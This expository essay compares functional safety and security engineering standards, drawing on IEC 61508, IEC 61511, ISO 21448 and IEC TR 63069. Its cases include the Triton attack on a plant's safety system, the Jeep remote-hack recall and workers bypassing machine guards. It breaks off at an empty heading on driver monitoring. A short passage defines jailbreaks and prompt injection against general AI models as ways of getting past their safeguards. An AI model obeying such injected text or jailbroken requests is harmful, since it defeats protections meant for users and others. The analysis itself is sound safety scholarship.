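# Adversarial users and the separation between functional safety and security

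## What do functional safety and security each assume about how things go wrong?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly when needed. Examples of these systems include the circuit that switches off an overheating motor, railway signalling, and a car's anti-lock brakes. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make a system do what its owner forbids. The two fields have largely separate standards and specialists. Functional safety engineers assume that parts wear out and designers make mistakes, while security specialists assume that somebody is looking for a way to make the system go wrong.

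The difference has become important for artificial intelligence because of general models, such as large language models, which are built for open-ended tasks rather than one fixed function. They take free-form input from almost anyone, including people who want them to misbehave.

### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

Safety engineers take their basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which was written for committees that draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Lundteigen's university lecture notes, *Functional Safety* (2026), use a washing machine as an example. The rotating drum and the water are the hazards, the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs, and the outcome can range from a wet floor to crushed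 fingers.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and what chance they have of avoiding or limiting the harm. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A product that is safe by this definition still carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much. The offshore oil and gas industry, for example, often works to a limit of one loss of a main safety function, such as the escape ways or the control room, in 10,000 years. Lundteigen points out that whoever sets such a threshold indirectly accepts that some deaths or injuries will occur.

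Guide 51 also sets out a procedure in which the designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces any intolerable risk to a tolerable level. To do this, the designer first tries to remove the hazard by design, then adds guards and protective devices, and relies on instructions to the user last. Guide 51 gives this order because guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. Its definition of misuse names the elderly, children and people with disabilities as users, but does not mention malice.

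### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety covers active protections, such as a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats. It doesn't cover passive ones, such as insulation that withstands the heat, although both guard against the same hazard. The reference standard for functional safety is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508. Its origins go back to the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays. Many engineers doubted that anyone could trust software with a safety task, because a software fault might stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it. The first edition appeared in 1998. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and the 2010 edition remains the published version until the third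 replaces it.

IEC (2004), in a short guide to the standard, separates what a safety function has to do from how likely it must be to do it. For a chemical reactor's shutdown function, the first requirement might be that when two of three pressure transmitters report a value above the limit, a controller closes the feed valves within half a second. The second requirement concerns safety integrity, the likelihood that the function works when the pressure rises, which depends on every component from the transmitters to the valves.

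IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that has to act less than once a year, the level depends on the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, the chance that the function fails to act when called on.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | In other words, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |
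| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |

Suppose the reactor's pressure exceeds the limit once every two years, and the shutdown function fails on average once in 200 demands, a failure probability of 0.005, which puts it in SIL 2. The dangerous event, high pressure with no shutdown, then happens 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 times per year, or once in 400 years. If the owner can tolerate it only once in 10,000 years, the plant needs either a better shutdown function or another layer of protection, such as a mechanical relief valve that works independently.

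Functions that act more often, or all the time, have a parallel scale in dangerous failures per hour. Both scales have a lower limit. The IEC allows no target below 0.00001 per demand for a single system because it considers that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Lundteigen reports that some industries regard even SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

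### Random failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508 recognises two kinds of cause, and such probabilities can be estimated by the usual methods for only one of them.

A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because something in the hardware has degraded. Engineers can't predict when a given valve will stick, but a large population of similar valves has a failure rate, which they usually treat as constant through the middle of a component's life. If a valve has a rate λ of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and the operator tests it every τ hours, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λτ/2, because a failure occurs on average halfway through the interval and leaves the valve out of action until the next test. With one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), that probability is about 0.0044, and testing twice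 as often would halve it.

A systematic failure has a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand list examples from the oil and gas industry: a gas detector with its cover left on after commissioning, a valve installed in the wrong direction, a programming error and an inadequate specification. Such a mistake causes a failure only when a certain condition arises, and does so again whenever that condition returns. A system that shows no systematic faults under one set of conditions may therefore still have them under another.

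Duplication, the usual remedy for random failures, helps much less here. If each of two shutdown channels fails randomly once in a hundred demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten thousand. But if both channels were specified with the same wrong pressure limit, both will ignore the same dangerous pressure. Bell, who chaired an IEC working group on functional safety, describes building the second channel with a different technology or programming language, but questions how well this works for software, where most mistakes may lie in the specification that both channels share.

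The standard relies on disciplined process because the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", as IEC put it. It grades techniques for specification, design, documentation and testing by integrity level, and requires more rigour at each higher level. A manufacturer that meets all the requirements for a level may claim that the function achieves the corresponding failure probability. This is a convention based on industrial experience and judgement. The figure behind a SIL 3 certificate is based partly on failure data for hardware wear and partly on the belief that careful work leaves few design mistakes.

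Lundteigen and Rausand note that if the triggering condition arrives at random, one can argue that the systematic failure also occurs at random, with the probability of the trigger. That seems reasonable for weather, vibration or an unlucky coincidence of sensor readings. But the argument requires the trigger to occur independently of the fault, and a person who knows of the fault can supply the trigger deliberately.

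### Assets, threats and the attacker's choice

Security analysis starts from assets, the things worth protecting. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) observe in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that these may include people, in which case security has the same aim as safety, but also industrial processes, intellectual property, information and an organisation's reputation. A threat is a way someone could cause the loss of an asset. The analyst then asks which weaknesses would let the threat succeed.

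The two fields' checklists show how differently their specialists think. A safety team reviewing the reactor goes through each pipe and vessel with guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse", which describe deviations such as more pressure or reverse flow. A security team may use STRIDE, a list of things that somebody does: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

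In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Peter Ladkin, who has written at length on computer safety, defines three terms for describing how a system can be attacked. A vulnerability is a mechanism that allows the system to enter a state from which harm follows. An exploit is a means of driving the system into that state, and a vector is a route by which an exploit gets inside a system that the attacker has to modify first. Ladkin explains how the chance of harm from a vulnerability changes over time. While nobody knows of the vulnerability, the system enters the harmful state only by accident, as often as ordinary operation causes it to. The same is true when someone has noticed the vulnerability but has no way to exploit it. Once an exploit exists, harm is far more likely, and its likelihood depends on whether anyone with access has the motive and skill to use the exploit.

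Ladkin concludes from this that probability is the wrong concept for security risk in engineering. He asks, for example, what the probability is that an exploiter has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. He proposes instead rating a vulnerability by how few barriers remain to exploiting it, and combining that rating with the severity of the harm. His proposal is not part of any standard.

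The conclusion is probably too strong as a general claim about probability, since people do estimate the odds of burglary and war. But the odds of an attack can change overnight while the equipment stays the same, and an engineer who knows everything about the equipment will not see the change coming. In one of Ladkin's examples, safety analysts assume from experience that a protective device in a building's electrical system malfunctions once a year. An intruder then gets in through a networked smart meter and reprograms the device so that it malfunctions. Staff reset it, and the intruder does the same the next day, so the device now malfunctions daily.

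### Two formulas for risk

The two fields therefore write down risk in ways that look alike:

safety risk = likelihood × severity

security risk = attack feasibility × impact

Automotive security engineers, for example, use the second form. Gleirscher and colleagues give a variant that replaces feasibility with threat and access, and includes business impact and confidentiality among the losses. In both fields, analysts often rate each factor and look up the result in a matrix instead of multiplying.

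Impact differs from severity mainly in being broader, since it includes losses such as a stolen recipe even if nobody gets hurt. Likelihood and attack feasibility measure different things. Likelihood is how often something happens, while attack feasibility is how easy an attack is, given the time, skill, equipment and access it takes. A feasibility rating doesn't imply any frequency, because an easy attack may never happen if nobody cares to make it, and a hard one may happen tomorrow. After that, the hard attack may no longer be hard, because whoever developed the exploit can sell it or give it away.

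In the reactor, an intruder might raise the controller's pressure limit so far that the shutdown never starts. The transmitters and valves would still work perfectly, and the calculated failure probability would still be 0.005. A security analyst might rate this attack "moderately feasible" and list the same explosion as its impact. The rating and the probability can't be soundly combined into one figure for the risk of an explosion, which is a problem for anyone responsible for both safety and security.

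### Terms for assurance and for AI models

Co-assurance means assuring safety and security in coordination, through either one joint process or two linked ones. Gleirscher and colleagues favour linked processes, in which the specialists work separately but exchange information and settle trade-offs at agreed points. An assurance case, such as a safety case or a security case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use.

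For general models, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop the model from producing or doing something harmful, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what users type. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in something it reads during a task, such as a web page, and the user may not know. An adversarial user is a person with ordinary access who deliberately tries to make a system behave in a forbidden way. Adaptive users change their approach after seeing how the system responded.

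A jailbreak can be described in the terms of both functional safety and security. In safety terms, it resembles the trigger of a systematic fault, because an input that worked once will often work again. It won't always, because models usually generate text partly at random. In security terms, a jailbreak is what Ladkin calls an external exploit. It uses a service that the system offers to everyone and modifies nothing inside the system, so the attacker needs no vector.

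## How do the standards separate accident from attack?

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider attacks as well as accidents when they identify hazards, but leaves nearly all further work on attacks to other standards. The car industry's standards separate the two earlier in the process, and may not cover one kind of deliberate act.

### The security clauses of IEC 61508

Ladkin collected the relevant clauses of IEC 61508:2010 in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, where they take up about a page. Their wording matters because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

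Under clause 1.2(m), the standard does not specify how to develop, run or maintain any security policies or services that a safety system may need. Clause 7.4.2.3, on hazard analysis, states that engineers *shall* determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". It then uses the weaker *should* for threat analysis, which it recommends if a malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat. If engineers have identified threats, clause 7.5.2.2 states that they *should* also analyse the system's vulnerabilities and write security requirements. Notes refer the reader to IEC 62443, a separate series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on either task.

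In the reactor example, the safety team must therefore record that an intruder could raise the controller's pressure limit and that the vessel might then burst. But no security clause requires the team to find out how the intruder would get in or to keep the intruder out.

Ladkin describes three ways an intruder can undermine a safety analysis. They can create a hazard, for example by letting more reactants into the vessel. They can make a known hazard more frequent, as in the earlier case of the protective device that malfunctioned daily. Or they can stop the safety function from acting, by blocking its sensors or changing its program. A team that skips the recommended threat analysis can therefore misjudge the hazards, their frequency and the protection, while still meeting every mandatory requirement ("shall") in the security clauses.

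The parts of the standard on hardware and software add very little on security. Part 2, on hardware, has no clause on it. Part 3, on software, has one, which requires the safety manual to give details of any security measures the developers may have taken. Ladkin (2019), in *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, objected that more than forty pages of software requirements take no explicit account of vulnerabilities. A program can earn the rating needed for a SIL 3 function while containing a vulnerability, and may no longer deserve that rating once somebody exploits it. Ladkin wanted assessors to check that software keeps its rating despite its vulnerabilities. He drafted about fifteen pages of amendments, which one of his first two readers thought could be shorter and the other thought were pointless.

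### The third edition

Ladkin served on both teams that maintain IEC 61508. According to his *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (2019), the members working on security had two incompatible proposals for the third edition. His own would have turned the recommendations into requirements, so that every hazard analysis included a security analysis and engineers had to write and meet the resulting security requirements. The other would have removed security from the standard completely. Its supporters compared security with electrical safety, which has its own standards and which IEC 61508 does not mention explicitly.

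The comparison has some force, because few people would want specialists in shutdown valves to write the rules on passwords. But it doesn't hold for the safety function itself. A controller that gives a technician an electric shock may still shut the reactor down when the pressure rises, whereas an intruder may have disabled that shutdown.

The committee adopted neither proposal in full. When the first committee draft came out, Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, complained that it left out cybersecurity almost completely. He was not a neutral observer, since he had cut back his work on the teams in December 2019 over this issue. But the draft that IEC put to the vote in February 2025 largely supports his complaint. It requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, but the next item in its scope excludes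 precautions to stop unauthorised people from damaging functional safety.

The 2025 draft had one stronger sentence, which called protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases of a system's life once an assessment had identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. IEC has since issued a scope statement for the final text that omits this sentence. The statement repeats that, apart from the requirements on hazard and risk analysis, the series has no binding requirements on malevolent action arising from a security risk. It refers readers elsewhere for both security and its coordination with safety.

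In early December 2026, a few weeks after the vote, IEC had not published the final text. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date. Unless the text changes before publication, the 2010 arrangement will stay in force.

### A stronger rule for process plants

IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants such as chemical works, requires more. Its main part, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, is still current (IEC, 2026). Under clause 8.2.4, a security risk assessment *shall* identify the vulnerabilities of the safety instrumented system, the sensors, controllers and valves that carry out the plant's safety functions. The assessors must describe the devices covered, the threats (including deliberate attacks on equipment and software), the possible consequences and their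 likelihood, and the measures taken. They must also consider each phase from design to maintenance.

Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design to withstand the identified risks. Other clauses require access protection on the maintenance interface, which an engineer can use to change the program or bypass a safety function. They also forbid forcing the system's inputs and outputs while the system is in service, unless procedures and access security cover the forcing.

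The rule has two weak points. A note allows the duty to fall on the plant's owner instead of the supplier, because the owner usually has the information about the surrounding network. This is sensible, but the people who designed the controller may then never see the assessment. The clause also requires the likelihood of an attack, the kind of figure Ladkin rejects for security risk.

Ladkin considers both standards inadequate. He compares them with weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, reported from nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators had charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. In 1992 a maintenance contractor's infected computer had passed malware into a control system through a carefully built private connection. Some equipment still had its factory password. IEC 61508 requires no specific action against any of these weaknesses, and IEC 61511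 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. Ladkin gives the example of the plant's security guards, who can watch each other when they patrol in pairs, but when one is typing, the other cannot necessarily see what the typing does.

He leaves the detailed comparison to the reader "as an exercise", and the verdict seems a little harsh on IEC 61511. A competent assessor who follows clause 8.2.4 should find the phones and the passwords, although clause 11.2.12 covers only the risks that the assessor has found.

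### The division of labour in cars

Carmakers began with a functional safety standard of their own, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Driver assistance introduced hazards it doesn't cover. A car can brake for a shadow, or fail to brake for a cyclist, even when every component and line of code works as specified, because the camera and the software that interprets its pictures aren't good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers these "functional insufficiencies".

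ISO concedes in the introduction to that standard that one could regard such insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. A pedestrian detector trained on too few night scenes is inadequate, but it does not depart from its intended function. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI in driver assistance, where opaque and partly random algorithms cause unpredictability that a search for faults will miss.

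ISO 21448 also contains a table that assigns each cause of a hazardous event to a standard. The version below leaves out some causes, such as weather and roadside equipment, and adds examples and a last row.

| Cause | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the electronics or software | The brake controller crashes | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of an AI algorithm | Low sun blinds the camera | ISO 21448 |
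| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The driver trusts the assistant and stops watching the road | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack on a security vulnerability | Someone sends forged messages over the car's network | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Feature abuse | The driver deliberately tricks the assistant into working unsupervised | Outside ISO 21448, and absent from its table |

The safety standards have thus already expanded once to cover accidents that occur without a fault, but that expansion did not cover intent. ISO 21448 excludes from its scope both cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse.

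### Feature abuse

The definition of feature abuse has widened. ISO's 2019 predecessor to the standard defined it as an intentional alteration to the system's operation. That fits an owner who rewires a sensor much better than a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a pair of hands, since the weight leaves the car's software and wiring unchanged. Under the 2019 wording, one could argue that this driver was a foreseeable misuser and therefore the safety engineers' responsibility. The 2022 wording probably puts the driver outside their responsibility, although the word "clearly" leaves some room for dispute, and a note in the introduction still mentions only intentional alterations. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot also alters nothing, and would fit the newer wording more easily than the older one.

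These drivers' behaviour would meet Guide 51's test for foreseeable misuse, since a carmaker can predict quite well that some people will try to get round a device that repeatedly alerts them. Unpredictability therefore can't be the reason for the exclusion. Such drivers differ from inattentive ones because they act intentionally.

Safety engineers may set such drivers aside, which would matter less if security engineers had to deal with them. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, covers managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning, according to its scope statement. ISO 21448 leaves attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities to that standard, so the question is whether the driver with the weight is exploiting such a vulnerability.

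There is a case for saying yes, because the car checks for hands on the wheel to stop people from doing this, and the driver deliberately defeats the check. But the driver has a right to be in the car and breaks into nothing, and the designers added the check for safety. A manufacturer can include the driver in its threat analysis, and a careful one might well do so, but neither scope statement requires it. A company could follow both standards in good faith while each team believed that the case belonged to the other.

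The industrial standards are clearer on this point. IEC 62443 defines an attack as a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) repeats this definition, which includes the "inside attack", where someone with authorised access uses the system in a way not approved by those who granted it. The driver is an attacker under this definition if the hands-on check counts as a security service and the carmaker's rules count as a security policy. A chatbot user who gets round a model's safeguards would also be an attacker if the provider's terms of use count as a security policy.

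Both car standards may change. ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, and ISO/SAE 21434 is under review.

### Security in the newer standards for AI

The first standards on AI in safety functions have mostly kept the existing boundary. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that use machine learning. Its scope covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An attacker might cause an inadequate output, so the wording does not strictly exclude attacks. But the document leaves hazard analysis to other vehicle safety standards, chiefly the two it adapts. If a team has excluded a hazard as feature abuse at that stage, nothing in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to reconsider it. The document has a section on preventing misuse once cars are on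 the road, and a table relating it to five other publications, none of which is a security standard.

The second document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, matters more for industry because IEC 61508 will rely on it. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into three classes, taken from earlier ISO/IEC guidance. The draft applies as it stands to the first class, but to the second only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. A joint group from the committees for AI and for functional safety is still writing that specification.

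Under its proposal, part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems* would give "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The designers of IEC 61508 already knew in 2010 that security can affect safety, and a designer would learn little more about security from the proposal alone. It discusses unpredictable behaviour, the difficulty of verifying what a model does and the possibility of systemic failure at some length, but does not return to attackers. The finished specification may say more.

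### The security environment

If two groups of specialists divide the work this way, each needs to know what it can assume about the other's half. IEC tried to settle this in IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report that explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is the security environment, which IEC defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". These countermeasures include protection for the perimeter, the units inside it, and the connections between those units.

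Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, reconstructs the procedure in four steps:

1. Security specialists analyse the threats and decide on countermeasures.
2. The countermeasures together make up the security environment.
3. Safety engineers carry out their own risk analysis on the assumption that security is taken care of.
4. They continue with the development of the system as usual.

Assuming there is no attacker is attractive because few safety engineers are security experts, and they might never finish if they had to consider an intelligent opponent at every valve. The failure probabilities described earlier also depend on this assumption, since they mean little if somebody may be tampering with the equipment.

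Ladkin gave an example of what can go wrong before the report came out, in *"Protected" Environments* (2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A control computer is in one building and the machine it controls is in another. Operators often separate them so that a turbine that tears itself apart damages only one building. Cables carry sensor readings one way and commands the other, perhaps through a repeater or two. The engineers designing the messages have been told that they are working inside a security environment. They add a checksum, a short number computed from each message that reveals accidental corruption on the line. They see no need for encryption, because they are allowed to assume that nobody hostile has access to the cable. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept the messages and replace them. The checksum doesn't protect against this, because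 anyone who changes a message can compute the matching number.

Two years later, Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the notion of a security environment "overly-strong" and the accompanying threat analysis incomplete. The definition requires countermeasures to be "effective", so a single overlooked weakness means that there was no security environment at all, and that the safety engineers relied on something that did not exist. Ladkin had asked in 2018 whether anyone knew of a real civilian safety system with such an impenetrable environment. He argued that if there are none, the idea does not belong in a standard, because standards should reflect what engineers can already do.

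The example counts more against the way the work is divided than against the report's written definition. The report's countermeasures cover the units inside the environment and the traffic between them, and its definition of an attack includes insiders, so a thorough security team should have noticed the repeater and asked for encryption or some other way of authenticating the messages. But the team would have to know that the cable carried safety commands, and the safety engineers, who did know, had been told that they could stop thinking about attack.

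Ladkin pointed out in 2019 that no one has to check the threat analysis for completeness before the safety engineers rely on it. He preferred the approach of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, whose description of a security environment lists the threats and who might carry them out. A reader can then see which dangers the protection was meant to cover. Under this approach, safety engineers can assume only that the system resists the listed attacks, not that it is secure, and they have to consider what happens if a different attack occurs. This still seems better, though it brings back much of the work that the security environment was supposed to save.

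*A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020) also criticized the report, calling it "a misleading guide" to cybersecurity in safety-critical digital systems. IEC nevertheless proposed in 2022 to turn it into a technical specification, which would contain binding requirements. The scope statement for the third edition of IEC 61508 recommends it for coordinating safety and security, but still as a technical report.

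A specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry group that sets rules for communication between industrial machines, covers the safe transmission of messages but describes no measures against malicious attack. It requires the finished plant to have a suitable security environment. Its compliance tests also leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying communication methods already provide enough.

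## How have conventional systems coped with attackers and with users who defeat safeguards?

Safety engineers who work inside a security environment assume that someone else has dealt with attackers, and carmakers may leave drivers who commit feature abuse out of their safety analysis. Attackers and users who defeat safeguards were causing trouble well before general models came into wide use. Outsiders reached the safety controllers of a chemical plant and the brakes of a Jeep, factory workers bypassed machine guards, and drivers fooled the devices that checked whether they were paying attention.

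### Triton

According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers used malware called Triton in June and August 2017 to target the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. This system shuts the plant down in an emergency. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees. The FBI considers this the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

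The attackers moved through the plant's business and control networks to the safety system, where the malware gave them full remote control of its controllers. Several controllers then detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. An investigation then uncovered the intruders.

This was partly a success for safety engineering, because the controllers shut down when something looked wrong, as designed. But bugs in the malware caused the anomaly, and without them the malware might have stayed in place until the plant needed its shutdown function. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, as an adaptive attacker would.

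Triton undermined the assumption that a safety function fails independently of the events that make it necessary. In the earlier reactor example, the shutdown function kept the dangerous event to once in 400 years. If an intruder disables the shutdown, the event happens every time the pressure exceeds the limit, which is once every two years. An intruder who can also raise the pressure can cause the event at any time.

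The attackers could do this only because they could reach the safety system from elsewhere. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes a worked example from the guidance to IEC 61511 in which neither the safety system nor the ordinary control system is connected to the internet or phone lines. Much of the FBI's advice is meant to achieve the same isolation, using a separate network, locked cabinets, and gateways that let data out but not in. But isolation failed in 2010, when the Stuxnet malware got into a closely guarded Iranian centrifuge plant, supposedly on a USB stick that an authorised person plugged in.

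Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, addressed the vulnerability in a version it released in June 2018, but older versions were still in use in 2022. Triton worked on only one controller model, and only with a few versions of its internal software, but the FBI warned that somebody could design a similar attack on other makes.

### The Jeep recall

The car industry got its first warning from a test. FCA US (2015), which made Jeeps, told the regulator that outside specialists had found a weakness in some of its car radios in January 2014. Somebody had left a communications port open by mistake, and the radio accepted commands through it without checking who sent them. The radio's supplier began work on improvements at once, and the first went into new cars in July 2014, but cars already on the road got no update until July 2015.

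That same month, a magazine described how researchers had taken remote control of one of the company's vehicles. They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) closing summary in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*. NHTSA asked the company to treat its software update as a safety recall. A company committee decided that the vulnerability was not legally a "defect", but agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles "as an abundance of caution".

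FCA had an argument that the vulnerability was not a safety defect, because it knew of no unauthorised remote access to any of its vehicles outside research. NHTSA's *Software security vulnerability* (2015), which opened the agency's inquiry into the recall, lists no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only incident in it is the researchers' demonstration. Yet FCA's *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, the letter to owners, said the company had decided that a safety defect existed, probably because such letters follow a fixed form.

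The usual recall paperwork also fitted the case badly. FCA US estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. That figure is hard to interpret for a software weakness, which every car running the software shares, though it would make sense for a batch of badly cast wheels. It may have been a placeholder.

Two safety assumptions failed here. The first was that a radio needs little attention from safety engineers because a broken radio only deprives the driver of music. This is true of accidental failures but not of attacks, because the radio was connected to a network that also carried commands to the brakes. The second was that a dangerous design will produce a record of failures. NHTSA (2016) rejected this assumption in a bulletin on automated safety technology, stating that if the root cause of a software hazard is known,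 a defect exists even when nothing has yet failed. ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies*, a law firm's commentary, quotes a stronger passage, evidently from an earlier draft, which called hackers' attempts to exploit vulnerabilities "foreseeable" and warned that a route from outside to a car's critical safety systems might compel a recall before any attack. NHTSA left that passage out of the final bulletin and deferred cybersecurity to later guidance, though it insisted that the subject was within its authority.

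The repair itself went well. The mobile network operator closed the port remotely, which removed the known long-range risk without any action by owners. This interrupted no services, since no customer needed the port open. FCA US also mailed USB drives with the new software, and its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles as remedied, or nearly 99%. NHTSA later reviewed 30 reports of suspected hacking or theft, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article, and confirmed no hacking in any of them.

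### Workers who bypass guards

A factory machine often has a guard door with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. Workers sometimes defeat the interlock so they can run the machine with the door open. They are authorized to be at the machine and rarely mean harm.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) was the first systematic attempt to measure how often safeguards are defeated in Germany. The researchers sent a general questionnaire to about 1,000 workplace safety experts and studied about 200 machines in detail. The experts estimated that safeguards were permanently or temporarily defeated on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Most of the machines with defeated safeguards that the researchers examined were recent models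 with the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old technology was not the cause.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022. The researchers recruited 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. They answered 16 questions in under five minutes. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on the other 17.2%. These estimates are volunteers' impressions, and they varied widely.

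A rough comparison of similar industries shows no sign that the problem has shrunk. The earlier estimate of 37% came from a project that concentrated on metalworking, and the newer estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6%. The newer overall estimate is lower, at 27%, and 57% of respondents believed that the problem had declined over the previous decade.

The survey is more informative about motives. Asked when people defeat safeguards, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52% setting up the machine, and 51% repairs. In all of these jobs a worker may need to watch the machine move, and a closed guard gets in the way. Half the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of the bypass, and a fifth had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard. Companies where superiors tolerated the practice did worse on each measure:

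| | Superiors tolerate it | Superiors do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' "huge influence". Managers probably do have some influence, but causation may also run the other way, because a superior is more likely to have noticed at least one bypassed guard where workers bypass more of them.

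### Designing out the incentive

Under ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, designers examine what workers would gain by defeating safeguards. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, explains how to use the standard's 2013 edition. The designer first considers every task on the machine, including setup, cleaning and fault-finding, and works out how to protect people during each. The designer then checks, preferably with the help of the machine's future operators, whether anyone would have an incentive to defeat the planned safeguards. Certifico's *EN ISO 12100* describes a matrix that DGUV's research institute offers for this check. Designers use it to identify the benefits of a bypass and get suggestions for removing them, ideally until none remain.

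For example, if a worker can set up a cutting machine only by watching the blade, the designer might add a setup mode in which the blade moves slowly, and only while a trained worker holds down a control. The worker can then see the blade without bypassing anything. If workers still have some incentive to bypass the interlock, the designer makes it harder to defeat and, where appropriate, has the control system check for signs that someone has defeated it. Rare tasks need the same care because workers don't always undo a bypass after the job that prompted it, as DGUV points out elsewhere.

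For machinery, DGUV treats simple, deliberate bypassing of safeguards as foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer should have considered and may be liable for. But the car standard ISO 21448 would probably class similar conduct as feature abuse and exclude it. The machinery approach at least makes someone responsible for preventing it.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or IEC TS 63074, covers security threats to the control systems that keep machines safe. It focuses on intentional malicious actions, but its scope excludes deliberate changes to wiring or components, as well as foreseeable misuse such as a physical bypass. These exclusions do little harm when a worker bypasses a guard to save time, because ISO 14119 covers that case. But if a worker rewires an interlock to injure a colleague, IEC TS 63074 excludes the method, and making the guard less inconvenient does not address the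 motive.

### Drivers who fool the monitoring

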